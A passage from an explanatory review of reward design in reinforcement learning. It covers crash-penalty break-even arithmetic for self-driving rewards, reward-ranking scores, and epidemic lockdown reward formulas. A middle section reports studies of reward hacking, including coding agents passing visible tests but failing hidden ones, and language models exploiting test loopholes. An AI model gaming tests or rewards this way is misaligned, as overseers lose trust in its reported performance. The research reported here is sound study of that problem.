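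The shaping terms mostly rewarded habits of good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In the one loophole that Knox and colleagues report, a simulated racing car failed to take the fastest line through bends partly because it was rewarded for staying in the centre of the track. They think they found nothing worse because designers work by trial and error and would have noticed and removed a spectacular loophole. Trial and error is less likely to catch a reward that gives progress the wrong weight relative to crashes, because the trained car may appear to drive sensibly.

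### The crash test

Knox and colleagues measured this exchange rate by estimating the return for three simple drives. In the first the car reaches its destination, in the second it crashes halfway, and in the third it never leaves its parking place. Suppose a policy crashes with probability p and otherwise succeeds. Its average return equals the return for staying parked when

(1 − p) × success + p × crash = idle,

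and solving for p gives

p = (success − idle) / (success − crash).

If the car crashes less often than this, driving scores higher than staying put.

One of the ten rewards, published by Isele and colleagues in 2018, was for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that waits until the time limit of 20 seconds uses up 100 steps and returns −1. So

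p = (0.8 + 1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.165.

Under this reward, a car that crashes on nearly one crossing in six scores as well as one that doesn't move. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so the first car collides once every 0.11 km.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with police-reported crashes in the United States. The strictest of the nine, for driving slowly through crowds, breaks even at one collision per 1.02 km. Their rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 works out to about one crash per 2,000 km, and they took a sober driver of that age to be 37 times safer. The collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to match even the drunk teenager's crash rate.

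For seven of the rewards, the test gives a p above 1, meaning that a guaranteed crash halfway through the trip scores higher than staying parked. One of these rewards came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and gives 1 for each metre of progress. As Knox and colleagues read it, the penalty for completely wrecking the car is 0.00002, the same as the reward for driving 0.02 millimetres. Driving half of a one-kilometre trip and then crashing scores 501, while staying parked scores 0. Another of the seven was written for a racing game, where road safety is irrelevant.

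The exact value of p depends on assumptions, but no plausible choice of them closes a gap of several thousandfold. Knox and colleagues left out discounting, for example, although nearly all the papers trained with it. With the intersection paper's discount factor of 0.99, p falls from 16.5% to about 13%. The time limit, which exists to stop a simulation from running too long, matters more. In scenes with a blocked view, the same paper let the car wait for 60 seconds instead of 20, which lowers the return for staying put to −3. If nothing else changes, p rises to 35%, which roughly doubles the acceptable risk of a crash.

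Engineers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained car crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move, and then it gets no practice. Most of these rewards were also written for simulators, where a crash does no harm. Knox and colleagues accept that the difficulty is real, but point out that the penalty needed to keep a learner cautious without stopping it from moving changes as the learner improves, while the value of avoiding a crash does not. They suggest, but did not test, starting from a policy that can already drive or raising the penalty during training from a low value to its true one.

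### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

The crash test compares three drives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended the idea to any set of runs that a person is able to rank. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties. Let P be the number of pairs of runs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y the number that tie only for the person. The score is

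(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

which, like tau, runs from −1 to 1. Computing it requires no training and no "correct" reward for comparison. The score also ignores potential-based shaping as long as the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

In their example, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A fourth option succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, for an average return of 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

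The example also shows how a dangerous reward can get a perfect score. By the crash test, this reward breaks even at a crash probability of 10/60, or one in six. If the person had ranked only the three definite outcomes, the two orders would have matched and the score would have been 1. The fault shows up only if somebody includes a gamble with odds in the right range. The score also gives every pair equal weight, so a disagreement over a slightly jerky stop lowers it as much as a disagreement over a fatal risk.

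Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They could consult a ranking of 12 runs that was presented as an expert's, but which the researchers had generated from the game's own measure of success. Without the score, participants chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. Six of the 11 did no better than chance, and three made no mistakes. With the score, participants were right 93% of the time, or 95% with an added chart of the rankings, and found the work less demanding.

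Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set all eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preference for each pair, and each clip's return under their current weights. Six of the 11 also saw the alignment score for their weights. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

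The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with groups this small, one person can change the result substantially. The control group's average and standard error match one complete success and four complete failures. Participants with the score still made many adjustments to their weights, averaging 44 compared with 50 for those without it. Agents trained with Lunar Lander's built-in reward landed every time.

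Because tuning remained laborious, Muslimani and colleagues also had a computer find the weights. Their method, Soft-TAC, replaces the count of agreeing and disagreeing pairs with a smooth curve, so that an algorithm can improve the weights in small steps. Agents trained on rewards that Soft-TAC learned from 148 of the expert's preferences landed on the pad 70% of the time. The usual way of learning a reward from preferences led to landings 50% of the time, but the difference was not significant. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Soft-TAC led to better lap times than both the usual method and the game's default reward.

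The smooth curve flattens out for pairs that the current reward gets badly wrong, so those pairs have almost no influence on the next adjustment. This protects the weights from the person's careless answers. In a safety-critical system, though, such a pair may be the one that shows a rare accident.

### Starting from the objectives

A ranking can reveal that a reward is faulty, but it doesn't supply a term the designer forgot. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) sets out a procedure that begins before there is any reward to check. The first step is to list what the user wants and keep asking why each item matters. On a car journey, for example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, so the real objective is a quick trip. Each objective then needs a measure, such as the trip's duration in seconds or its cost in dollars.

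The designer usually ends up with too many measurements, several of which reflect the same thing. To narrow them down, the designer draws a diagram of which measurements cause which and scores each one by how hard it is to measure. A measurement counts as covered if the reward includes it or if all of its direct causes are covered. A standard network-flow algorithm then finds the set with the lowest total score that covers everything the designer cares about.

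The last step sets the weights by asking the user to choose between hypothetical outcomes. If a passenger would pay $4 but not $8 to save ten minutes, a minute is worth between 40 and 80 cents, and the next question might offer the ten minutes for $6. When the reward has many terms, each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the method picks questions that rule out a large share of them. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms, and logarithmically with the precision required. The logarithmic growth suits safety, where the right weights can be very far apart, because about 18 halvings can search a range from 1 to 180,000. People would still have to give sensible answers about very small risks of death.

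Shi and Knox assume that the right reward is a weighted sum, which rules out strict priorities and limits on risk. They also assume that every objective has a measurable stand-in, that the designer can work out the causes, and that the user answers consistently. The procedure skips questions that earlier answers have already settled, so its constraints never conflict, but one mistaken answer can permanently remove the correct weights.

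Their own example shows how much depends on the choice of measurements. It uses peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, as a proxy for collisions. A car that brakes hard to avoid a child would score badly on both. Replacing an outcome with its causes also moves the reward back towards the driving habits that Knox and colleagues criticised in 2021. It works only if the diagram includes every important cause.

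In that earlier paper, Knox and colleagues raised the alternative of expressing every term in money, so that the terms add up without separate weights. Governments already do this for risks to life, and in 2020 the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life. Engineers still have to choose what to measure. If the reward is proportional to the fraction of a route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

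Bradley Knox helped write the driving review, the Hungry Thirsty study, the 2025 paper on the alignment score and the paper on the new framework, so much of the work identifying these mistakes and proposing fixes comes from one circle of researchers. The alignment score has been tested in two small user studies. Shi and Knox support the framework with proofs and a few illustrative tables about driving, but they don't train a policy or test the framework with people writing rewards.

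## What does a learner do with a reward that is slightly wrong?

Many faults in published driving rewards are matters of degree, such as a crash penalty that is too small or a bonus for a habit that usually helps. They would matter less if a slightly wrong reward led only to slightly wrong behaviour. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether this is so. For each task they wrote two reward functions, a faulty proxy and a "true" reward that represents what the user wants. They trained policies on the proxy alone and scored them on both.

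### Nine faulty rewards

The tasks run in four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the epidemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the policy decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the five-stage social-distancing rules. In the third, the policy doses insulin every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

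Pan and colleagues sorted faults in proxy rewards into three kinds. A proxy can contain the right terms with the wrong weights. It can measure the right concept with the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time. Or it can have the wrong scope, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall as the network grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
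|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weight | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Weight | No | – |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes | Yes |
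| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Measure | Yes | No |

In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues varied the size of the policy's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular size and the policy's behavior visibly changed. They call these changes phase transitions, and a team extrapolating from its smaller networks would have had little warning of them.

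They also made the learner more capable in other ways. When the traffic policy could choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. More testing for infection, which gives the epidemic policy better information, also slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, larger networks had done no harm, but longer training on the proxy that underweights smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. A "no" in the table therefore applies only to network size.

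### What the larger networks did

On the merging road, small networks let the self-driving car join the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Stopping can earn a higher reward because it can raise the average speed of all the cars. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car merges, the 20 slow from 30 to 27 metres per second and the merging car travels at 25, for an average of 26.9. If it stops, the 20 cars travel at 30 and it travels at 0, for an average of 28.6.

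By average commute time, however, merging is better than stopping. Over 600 metres, the average trip takes 22 seconds if the car merges and 33 seconds if it stops for five minutes, and the average keeps rising the longer it waits. The two measures disagree because one stationary car can raise the average commute without limit, while lowering the average speed only by its own small share.

In the epidemic task, the proxy counts public health and the economy but ignores politics. The larger network tightened the rules much earlier than the smaller one, before intensive care units had filled up, which kept both the average number of patients in intensive care and the average severity of the rules low. This policy was better by the proxy's measure, but it imposes strict rules when people can see few signs of disease, which may cause unrest. Whether this counts as a failure depends entirely on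 the political term that the proxy omits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists that term's weight as 10 in its version of the task, the same as the weight on infections, so this proxy is more than slightly wrong.

The insulin policy changed gradually. Its proxy reward is a medical index of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while the true reward is the expected cost to a patient who pays for treatment. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks reduced the risk more than the smaller ones, but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall.

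### Correlation and detection

Pan and colleagues checked whether their proxies were simply bad by measuring the correlation between proxy and true returns. They ran two policies 30 times each, one from the first 1% of training and the one with the highest proxy reward. Only the average-speed proxy on the merging road gave a negative correlation. In the other settings the correlation was positive and stayed high after training, though lower than at the start. An engineer could therefore find that a proxy correlates well with a trusted measure of success and still have a reward that fails with a larger network. The correlation covers only runs from the current policy, and a stronger learner will produce different ones.

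If correlation gives no warning, the policy's behaviour might. Pan and colleagues built detectors that start from a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable. As an unknown policy runs, the detector compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situation and turns the differences into a suspicion score. They measured how often a bad policy gets a higher score than an acceptable one, where guessing would achieve 50%.

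A detector that averaged the differences scored 88.9% on the lane-change fault at the bottleneck, but only 52.7% on the car that stops merging and 45.2% on the early lockdown. Another, which used the range of the differences, scored 88.1% on the lockdown and 57.1% on the scope fault. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, and nobody can pick the right detector for a new fault without having examples of it. Each task also had only 10 to 23 policies, so even the good scores are rough estimates.

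### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a proxy would need for hacking to be impossible. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that moving from π to π′ improves the proxy and harms the real aim. If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable.

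Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom looks safe. It ignores the kitchen, but no choice of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy while being worth less to the owner.

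That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the kitchen, while another tosses a coin each day to decide whether to clean the attic. The owner values the first at 1 and the second at 0.5, but the proxy gives them 0 and 0.5, which reverses the order. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same score. Considering only policies close to the best, or only those with almost no randomness, doesn't help. For any finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies exist.

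The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking, but gives little indication of how likely hacking is. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts any pair of policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite order, including policies that training would never reach.

### How training turns against the user

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the true reward changes during training on a proxy. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, this means that as training increases the proxy reward, the true reward rises at first, then falls.

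They explain this geometrically. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random. Training moves through the solid roughly in the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest until it reaches a face, then continues along that face.

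A two-variable version of the warehouse example shows the effect. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe a policy: x is the share of packages delivered, and y is the share of trips through the aisle where people work. The proxy is 2x + y, which favors the aisle because it is quick, and the true reward is 2x − y. Training starts with both x and y at zero and raises x by two units for every unit of y. When x reaches 1 and y reaches 0.5, the proxy is 2.5 and the true reward is 1.5. Since x can't rise further, training then raises y alone. By the time y reaches 1, the proxy has risen to 3 and the true reward has fallen to 1.

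The two rewards point in directions 53 degrees apart in this plane. If the angle is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, the true reward is certain to rise until training reaches a face. It may start to fall at that face or any later one, but this is less likely when the angle is small.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop. The engineer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle, and training stops once the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below

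sin θ × the length of the proxy's reward vector.

In the example, sin 53° is 0.8 and the vector (2, 1) has length 2.24, so the threshold is 1.79. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance. The slide along the edge gains only 1, which is below the threshold, so training stops at the edge, where the true reward is highest on the path.

The rule is pessimistic because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the edge would have lost 0.5 out of 3 with no benefit. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial environments with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented all of these falls, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments. The rule also fails if the real angle is larger than the engineer's limit.

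### Were the faults too artificial?

Pan and colleagues chose the faults themselves, so their five failures out of nine don't measure how often real rewards fail. They also chose which reward to call true. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the same insulin simulator but swaps the true and proxy rewards. Its proxy is cost, and the trained policy sacrifices the patient's health to save money.

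Accidental faults are easy to find, though, both in the published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed and in the rewards that people wrote for the Hungry Thirsty task. Neither study shows how often an engineer who watches the trained policy would miss such faults.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the planted proxies are typical of the rewards people write. A designer imagines ordinary behaviour and picks a quantity that tracks the goal in it. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions of some base policy, such as a model of human driving. Average speed meets this definition because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for average speed, but they measured it on policies they had trained. Laidlaw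 and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

The definition leads to a remedy, which is to penalise the learner for visiting states and actions that are rare under the base policy. If r is the correlation and χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

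with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.7 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.41. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.61 and guarantees no improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues retrained policies on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks, using cost as the proxy reward in the insulin task. The median true rewards over five runs are below, with the traffic and insulin figures in thousands.

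| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In traffic and insulin dosing, the penalty achieves about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy. In the epidemic it achieves only 11%, perhaps because staying near past behaviour can't make up for a political term missing from the learner's reward. These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have.

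Penalising only unusual actions, instead of unusual states and actions, gave no improvement over the base policy in the epidemic or insulin tasks. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost normal, but the differences build up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. This may partly explain why Pan and colleagues' detectors, which also compare actions, did so badly on some tasks.

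Liu and colleagues go further and train against the worst reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case scores than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and stayed competitive on the true reward. They chose r without using the true reward, but acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it yet. Correlation also doesn't constrain the true reward in states that the base policy never visits, where it could be arbitrarily low.

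Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correct the proxy itself, using simulated preferences between runs of the trained policy and runs of a reference policy. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in every task. But when training on the repaired insulin reward continued for longer than it had during the repair process, the policy eventually got worse again.

### Do more capable learners still do worse?

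Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to worsen as models grew, unless someone found countermeasures. Most recent tests of this prediction use language models, and the trend has not held for model size.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that take an image and a question and must answer harmless requests but refuse risky ones. The reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A larger model, acting as judge, classed 42.6% of responses as hacking when the trained model had 2 billion parameters, and 18.3% when it had 32 billion. Even so, 54.9% of the largest model's responses were worse than before reinforcement learning. A reward that also checked the answer lowered the hacking rate to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest. The benefit of size also depended on the learning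 algorithm. When the reward was given for one exact refusal phrase, the rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO as model size rose from 2 to 8 billion parameters, but stayed at 67–68% with RLOO.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs against visible tests of single features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores. Inability to build a working program probably explains part of the gap. The larger gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found no significant trend in reward hacking over time across developers, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

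One plausible reason for the difference is whether the intended behaviour can earn the full reward. Stopping on the ramp gives a higher average speed than merging can, so a better learner stops there. A correct program passes every test, and a capable model can write one. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this explanation. When its experiments limited how many correct solutions counted towards each training update, models returned to hacking sooner. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise found that most models hack more as tasks get harder. Yao and colleagues' refusal reward fits the explanation less well, because the wrong behaviour earned more reward there and larger models still hacked less. Controllers for physical systems may well be closer to the merging example, since their rewards add up competing quantities and seldom have a perfect score that the intended behaviour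 can reach.

Longer training on a faulty reward can still make performance worse, as it did in Riverraid. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three known loopholes. The score on those tests rose to 0.86, while the score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

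Beigi and colleagues then tried to repair the reward partway through training. When they closed two loopholes, the model began exploiting the third. Switching to the complete tests cut the hacking rate from 40% to 3%. But when they brought back the faulty tests 80 steps later, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. An engineer who fixes a reward in rounds therefore has some reason to restart training from a policy that never learned the loophole.

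## How are illness and lockdown weighed against each other in epidemic control?

In Pan and colleagues' epidemic task, the early lockdown counted as a failure only because the true reward included a political cost that the proxy left out. Anyone who writes a reward for epidemic control has to decide which costs to count and how much illness each is worth. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026) reviewed 13 studies that trained neural networks to choose restrictions. Eleven weighed the severity of the epidemic against a social or economic cost, in very different ways.

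### A simulated epidemic

Nobody can let a learner try out lockdowns on a real country, so it practises on a model. A common choice is the susceptible-exposed-infectious-recovered (SEIR) model, which sorts the population into four groups. Susceptible people can catch the disease. Exposed people have caught it but can't pass it on yet, infectious people can, and recovered people are immune. If S of the N people are susceptible and I are infectious, then

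new infections per day = β × S × I / N,

where β is the transmission rate. People leave the exposed and infectious groups at fixed average rates. Restrictions reduce contacts and so lower β. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, and infections grow exponentially for as long as each infectious person infects more than one other.

When epidemic control is modelled as a Markov decision process, the state is the size of each group and the action is the level of restrictions for the next day or week. Epidemiology can supply every part of this model except the reward.

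### What a week of closure costs

*Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control* (Libin, Moonens and colleagues, 2020) limits school closures directly instead of penalizing them in the reward. It models an influenza pandemic in the 379 administrative districts of Great Britain, and the learner decides each week whether a district's schools open or close. The weekly reward is minus the number of people infected that week. With this reward alone, the learner could keep schools closed throughout, so each district gets a budget of two, four or six weeks of closure. The remaining budget is part of the state, and once it reaches zero the schools stay open.

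An epidemic in one district lasts at most 25 weeks, so there are about 250,000 ways to place up to six closed weeks. Libin and colleagues searched all of them for ten districts, using a version of the model without randomness, and the learned policies matched the best plan in every district. A single learner controlling 11 neighbouring districts in Cornwall and Devon also prevented more infections than 11 learners trained separately. The learners therefore optimised the reward well, but somebody still has to decide whether to allow six closed weeks or eight, and a learner has no reason to leave weeks unused in a mild epidemic.

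Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020), in *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning*, priced everything instead. Their learner decides every week which of India's 640 districts to lock down. At the end of a simulated year, a district with population ρ scores

2 − (250,000 × deaths/ρ + 100,000 × infections/ρ + days of lockdown/364).

In an average district of two million people, the penalty is 0.05 for an infection, 0.125 for a death and 0.019 for a week of lockdown. The paper explicitly equates one week of lockdown with 0.4 infections or 0.15 deaths.

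The same formula penalizes locking down two million people for a year as much as 20 infections or eight deaths. At the US Department of Transportation's $11.6 million per statistical life, this puts the cost of a week of lockdown at about 89 cents per person, and a lower figure for India would reduce it further. Deaths also add little to the penalty. In this disease model, 80% of infected people develop symptoms and 2% of those die, so 1,000 infections lead to about 16 deaths. The infections add 50 to the penalty and the deaths add 2.

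With such a small penalty for lockdown, the learned policy predictably closed many districts early and reopened them slowly. It still used fewer lockdowns than two simple threshold rules and led to fewer infections and deaths. The stated exchange rate is also not quite the one used in training. The learner was trained on the average of the final score and a weekly reward, and the weekly formula, as printed, also divides the lockdown penalty by the population. This makes a week of lockdown negligible next to a single infection. Khadilkar and colleagues warn against using their results for public policy without context, and point out that users can change all the penalties. Because the paper states its exchange rate, a health minister who reads it can reject that rate.

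A penalty can also be added to the reward to make training work. *COVID-19 Pandemic Cyclic Lockdown Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning* (Arango and Pelov, 2020) simulates a region of 20 million people with 2,000 intensive care beds. Each day the learner chooses between opening and lockdown, aiming to keep occupancy as close as possible to 1,400 beds. This target is meant to allow as much economic activity as the hospitals can bear. The first reward was a penalty proportional to the distance from the target, and it gave "very unstable results", with some training runs producing a good policy and others a very poor one.

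Arango and Pelov suspect that the learner couldn't distinguish the value of opening from that of lockdown. This is plausible, because in their model a lockdown takes at least 11 days to bring occupancy down, so one day's choice has little visible effect. The formula may have made things worse, because as printed it penalises only occupancy above the target, so a permanent lockdown would get a perfect score.

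Arango and Pelov's second reward penalizes each day of lockdown by 0.1 and adds a penalty for excess patients once occupancy is more than 70 beds over the target. Before weighting, 70 excess beds carry the same penalty as one day of lockdown. The researchers then multiplied the bed penalty by a weight, which determines how many excess intensive care beds count as much as a day of lockdown. They tuned this weight by hand for each model over many trial runs, the same trial and error that Booth and colleagues found among practitioners.

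The second reward worked. In a simulation where each infected person infected 1.7 others during open periods, the learned policy alternated about three open days with six days of lockdown. Over 270 days, 12,810 people died, compared with 19,553 under a fixed rule that imposes a lockdown when more than 1,400 beds are occupied and lifts it when occupancy falls below that number. The fixed rule reacts too late, and occupancy under it peaked at 3,520 beds. It kept the region open for slightly more of each cycle, 37% compared with about a third under the learned policy.

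Closing a region of 20 million people every few days looks attractive partly because the reward doesn't penalise switching and the simulated public changes its behaviour instantly. Arango and Pelov argue that businesses could adapt to short closures more easily than to long ones. Two studies in Bolshov and Chumachenko's review instead penalised frequent changes.

### A reward for England's intensive care units

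Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, compared learned policies with what the government actually did in England. Their reward for a day with y COVID-19 patients in intensive care is

−100,000 if y is above 6,000, and

−(κ₁ × y + κ₂ × C) otherwise.

The weights κ₁ and κ₂ set the importance of patients and restrictions. C is the cost of restrictions, and it depends on ℓ, the number of days in a row that restrictions at least this strict have been in force:

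- no restrictions: 0
- mild closures, such as a limit of six people at gatherings: 50 × log(1 + ℓ)
- semi-lockdown, such as working from home: 200 × ℓ
- full lockdown: 800 × ℓ

The penalty for a lockdown thus grows with every day it lasts, which is a reasonable way to represent mounting economic damage and fatigue. The formula doesn't include deaths. Iannucci and colleagues developed it through simulations and discussions with experts, and describe it as illustrative and something policymakers can change.

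The paper doesn't work out what these constants imply, but the arithmetic is short if both weights are 1. The restrictions in twenty straight days of full lockdown cost

800 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 168,000.

Two ten-day lockdowns, with a pause between them in which the government lifts all restrictions, cost

2 × 800 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 88,000.

Both plans contain twenty days of lockdown, but the pause resets the counter and nearly halves the total lockdown penalty. Businesses and families might well welcome a break, but it is unlikely to undo the damage of the first ten days. The government would have to decide whether the pause is worth the extra infections, and the large reduction in the penalty favors pausing.

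The controllers also don't receive the counter ℓ as an input. They choose restrictions from the number of intensive care patients alone, although one more day of full lockdown carries a penalty of 800 in an open country and 16,800 in one that has already been locked down for twenty days. As in the problem of the two shelves, the right action depends on something missing from the state. Iannucci and colleagues note that adding ℓ to the state would restore a standard Markov decision process, but they leave it out for simplicity.

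Above 6,000 patients, the reward is −100,000 whatever else happens. A day with 6,001 patients scores the same as a day with 20,000, and full lockdown scores the same as no restrictions. Getting back below the threshold still improves the learner's reward. But if the learner can't do that within the 100 days it plans ahead, reducing 20,000 patients to 7,000 doesn't improve its reward, even though the reduction would matter a great deal to the hospitals.

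The flat penalty for overwhelmed hospitals can even be lower than the penalty for a day of lockdown. On the 121st day of an unbroken lockdown, the restrictions add 96,800 to the penalty. With 4,000 patients in intensive care, the day's total is 100,800, so the formula treats this day as worse than one when the hospitals are overwhelmed.

In their experiments, Iannucci and colleagues used a threshold of 5,000 beds, a penalty of 1,000,000 and κ₂ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with κ₁ fixed at 1. The larger penalty removes the last problem, because no day of lockdown in the 300-day simulation could be penalized as heavily. The other two problems remain. With κ₂ at 0.2, twenty straight days of lockdown are penalized by 33,600 and the interrupted version by 17,600, and the score is still flat above the threshold.

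The simulated period began in August 2020, with a new decision every ten days. One controller used three occupancy thresholds to switch between the four levels of restriction. The other used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Both trained on simulated epidemics that the program kept updating with the latest intensive care figures.

With the lockdown weight at 0.2, both controllers had fewer patients in intensive care and a higher total reward than the government's actual policy. As the weight rose to 0.5 and 0.8, they used strict measures less and had more patients. Iannucci and colleagues report that intensive care use was still substantially below the historical level. The two controllers earned similar rewards at 0.2, but Q-learning did better at the higher weights. A simpler Q-learner that learned only from the 30 decisions as they happened,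 without simulated practice, did worse than the government.

The comparison between the controllers is complicated by how they discount the future. Both use a discount factor of 0.95, but the threshold controller applies it every day and the Q-learner every ten days. A patient in intensive care 30 days from now therefore counts for 21% of a patient today under the threshold controller and 86% under the Q-learner. Iannucci and colleagues attribute the Q-learner's advantage to its flexibility and more efficient computation, but some of it may come from giving future outcomes more weight.

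Iannucci and colleagues advise imposing restrictions slightly earlier and relaxing strict ones somewhat earlier too. The advice to relax earlier closely fits the formula, which penalises the last days of a lockdown most heavily. They concede that their improvements depend partly on their choice of reward, and say that they tried several values of one weight to control for this. But that doesn't test the shape of the formula, and ministers in 2020 were not trying to maximise it. The result is good evidence that the controllers can optimise this reward in the simulator, but much weaker evidence that England would have been better off under their control.

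### Five rewards for one person

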